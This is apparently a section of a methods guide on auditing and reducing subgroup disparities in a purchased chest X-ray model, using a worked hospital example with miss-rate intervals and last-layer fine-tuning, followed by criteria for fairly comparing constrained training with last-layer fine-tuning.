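### A hospital with few labelled minority patients

Suppose a hospital has bought a chest X-ray model that detects fluid around the lungs. The hospital has the model's weights but cannot rerun the training. It also has 8,000 labelled X-rays of its own, each from a different patient. Of these patients, 400 belong to an ethnic minority, and 100 of the 400 have the condition.

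A hospital should first count the patients its model misses at the threshold it uses. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a chest X-ray model can rank patients acceptably and still miss people with rare conditions because they score below the threshold, especially in some subgroups. Training for the worst group did not by itself remove these misses.

Suppose the model misses 30% of the 100 ill minority patients and 15% of the 1,900 other ill patients. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. The disparity is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

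Unlabelled X-rays could narrow that interval. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combined 500 labelled chest X-rays with 64,740 unlabelled ones. Adding the unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated gap between the sexes in true positive rate by 61%, about the same benefit as 2.6 times as many labelled images. The gain could differ for a small minority.

Next, the hospital should check whether the features are good enough. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares each subgroup's AUC with the overall AUC. This comparison helps show whether the features are the problem, though it does not count missed patients. Suppose the AUC is as high for the hospital's minority patients as for everyone else. The model then ranks them well, and adjusting the last layer or the threshold may be enough.

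The choice then depends on whether the hospital can use ethnicity when it reads a new X-ray. If it can, a separate threshold is safer, because it requires estimating only one number from the few minority patients. In the chest X-ray tests by Marcinkevičs and colleagues, with about 1,000 validation images, post-processing that used ethnicity reduced the ethnic gap much more than fine-tuning did.

If many patients' records instead lack ethnicity, the best choice is to fine-tune the last layer, with a fairness penalty and a second penalty for moving far from the original predictions. Training more of the network would be risky with so little data. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned on between 10,360 and 14,950 chest X-rays and found that the AUC tended to fall if they trained for too long. The hospital also has no reason to discard most of its other patients' records to achieve exact balance.

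Holding out half of the minority patients for testing would leave only 50 who are ill. Because last-layer training is quick, the hospital can use five-fold cross-validation instead. It divides the patients into five parts, fine-tunes on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing once.

Suppose fine-tuning finds 16 of the ill minority patients the original model missed but misses 4 it had found. The miss rate falls by 12 points, with a standard error of

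√(16 + 4 − 12²/100) / 100 = 0.043

The 95% interval is therefore about 4 to 20 points. With only 50 patients and the same proportions, it would be about 0 to 24. These intervals are approximate, partly because the five models share most of their training data.

The hospital should adopt the new layer only if false alarms and missed diagnoses among other patients remain acceptable. It should then keep checking the model on new patients. If the AUC had been much lower for minority patients, the hospital would have done better to collect more labelled images and fine-tune more layers, or to ask the vendor to retrain the model.

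### How to compare the approaches fairly

No published comparison of constrained training with last-layer fine-tuning appears to meet all of the following conditions.

1. **Give both approaches the same data and labels.** Hill and colleagues did this for standard training. Constrained training should also have the option of balancing its data. Researchers should repeat the comparison with different numbers of group labels, such as 50, 500 and 5,000, because the better approach may change.

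2. **Tune both equally.** Each approach should get the same number of trials or the same computing time. The search should include weight decay, early stopping and flooding. Standard training and balanced training without a penalty should be included as controls, with the same tuning.

3. **Set the test data aside first.** This has to happen before anyone builds a balanced set or chooses a penalty weight. Some members of the rarest group also have to remain available for tuning. On CelebA, for example, researchers could use half of the 182 blond men in the validation set to fit the last layer and the other half to choose settings.

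4. **Use several seeds.** Each run should train a new representation as well as a new last layer. The results should show the variation between runs separately from the uncertainty due to the test sample.

5. **Report an interval for the smallest group.** If two classifiers disagree about 10% of the blond men, CelebA's test set cannot reliably detect a difference of less than about five points in their accuracy on that group. Detecting a difference of two points would take about 960 blond men instead of 180.

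6. **Compare whole trade-off curves.** A single penalty weight can make one method look fairer and the other more accurate. Researchers should vary the weight for both and compare accuracy at the same level of disparity. They should also publish each group's error rates, which would reveal any levelling down.
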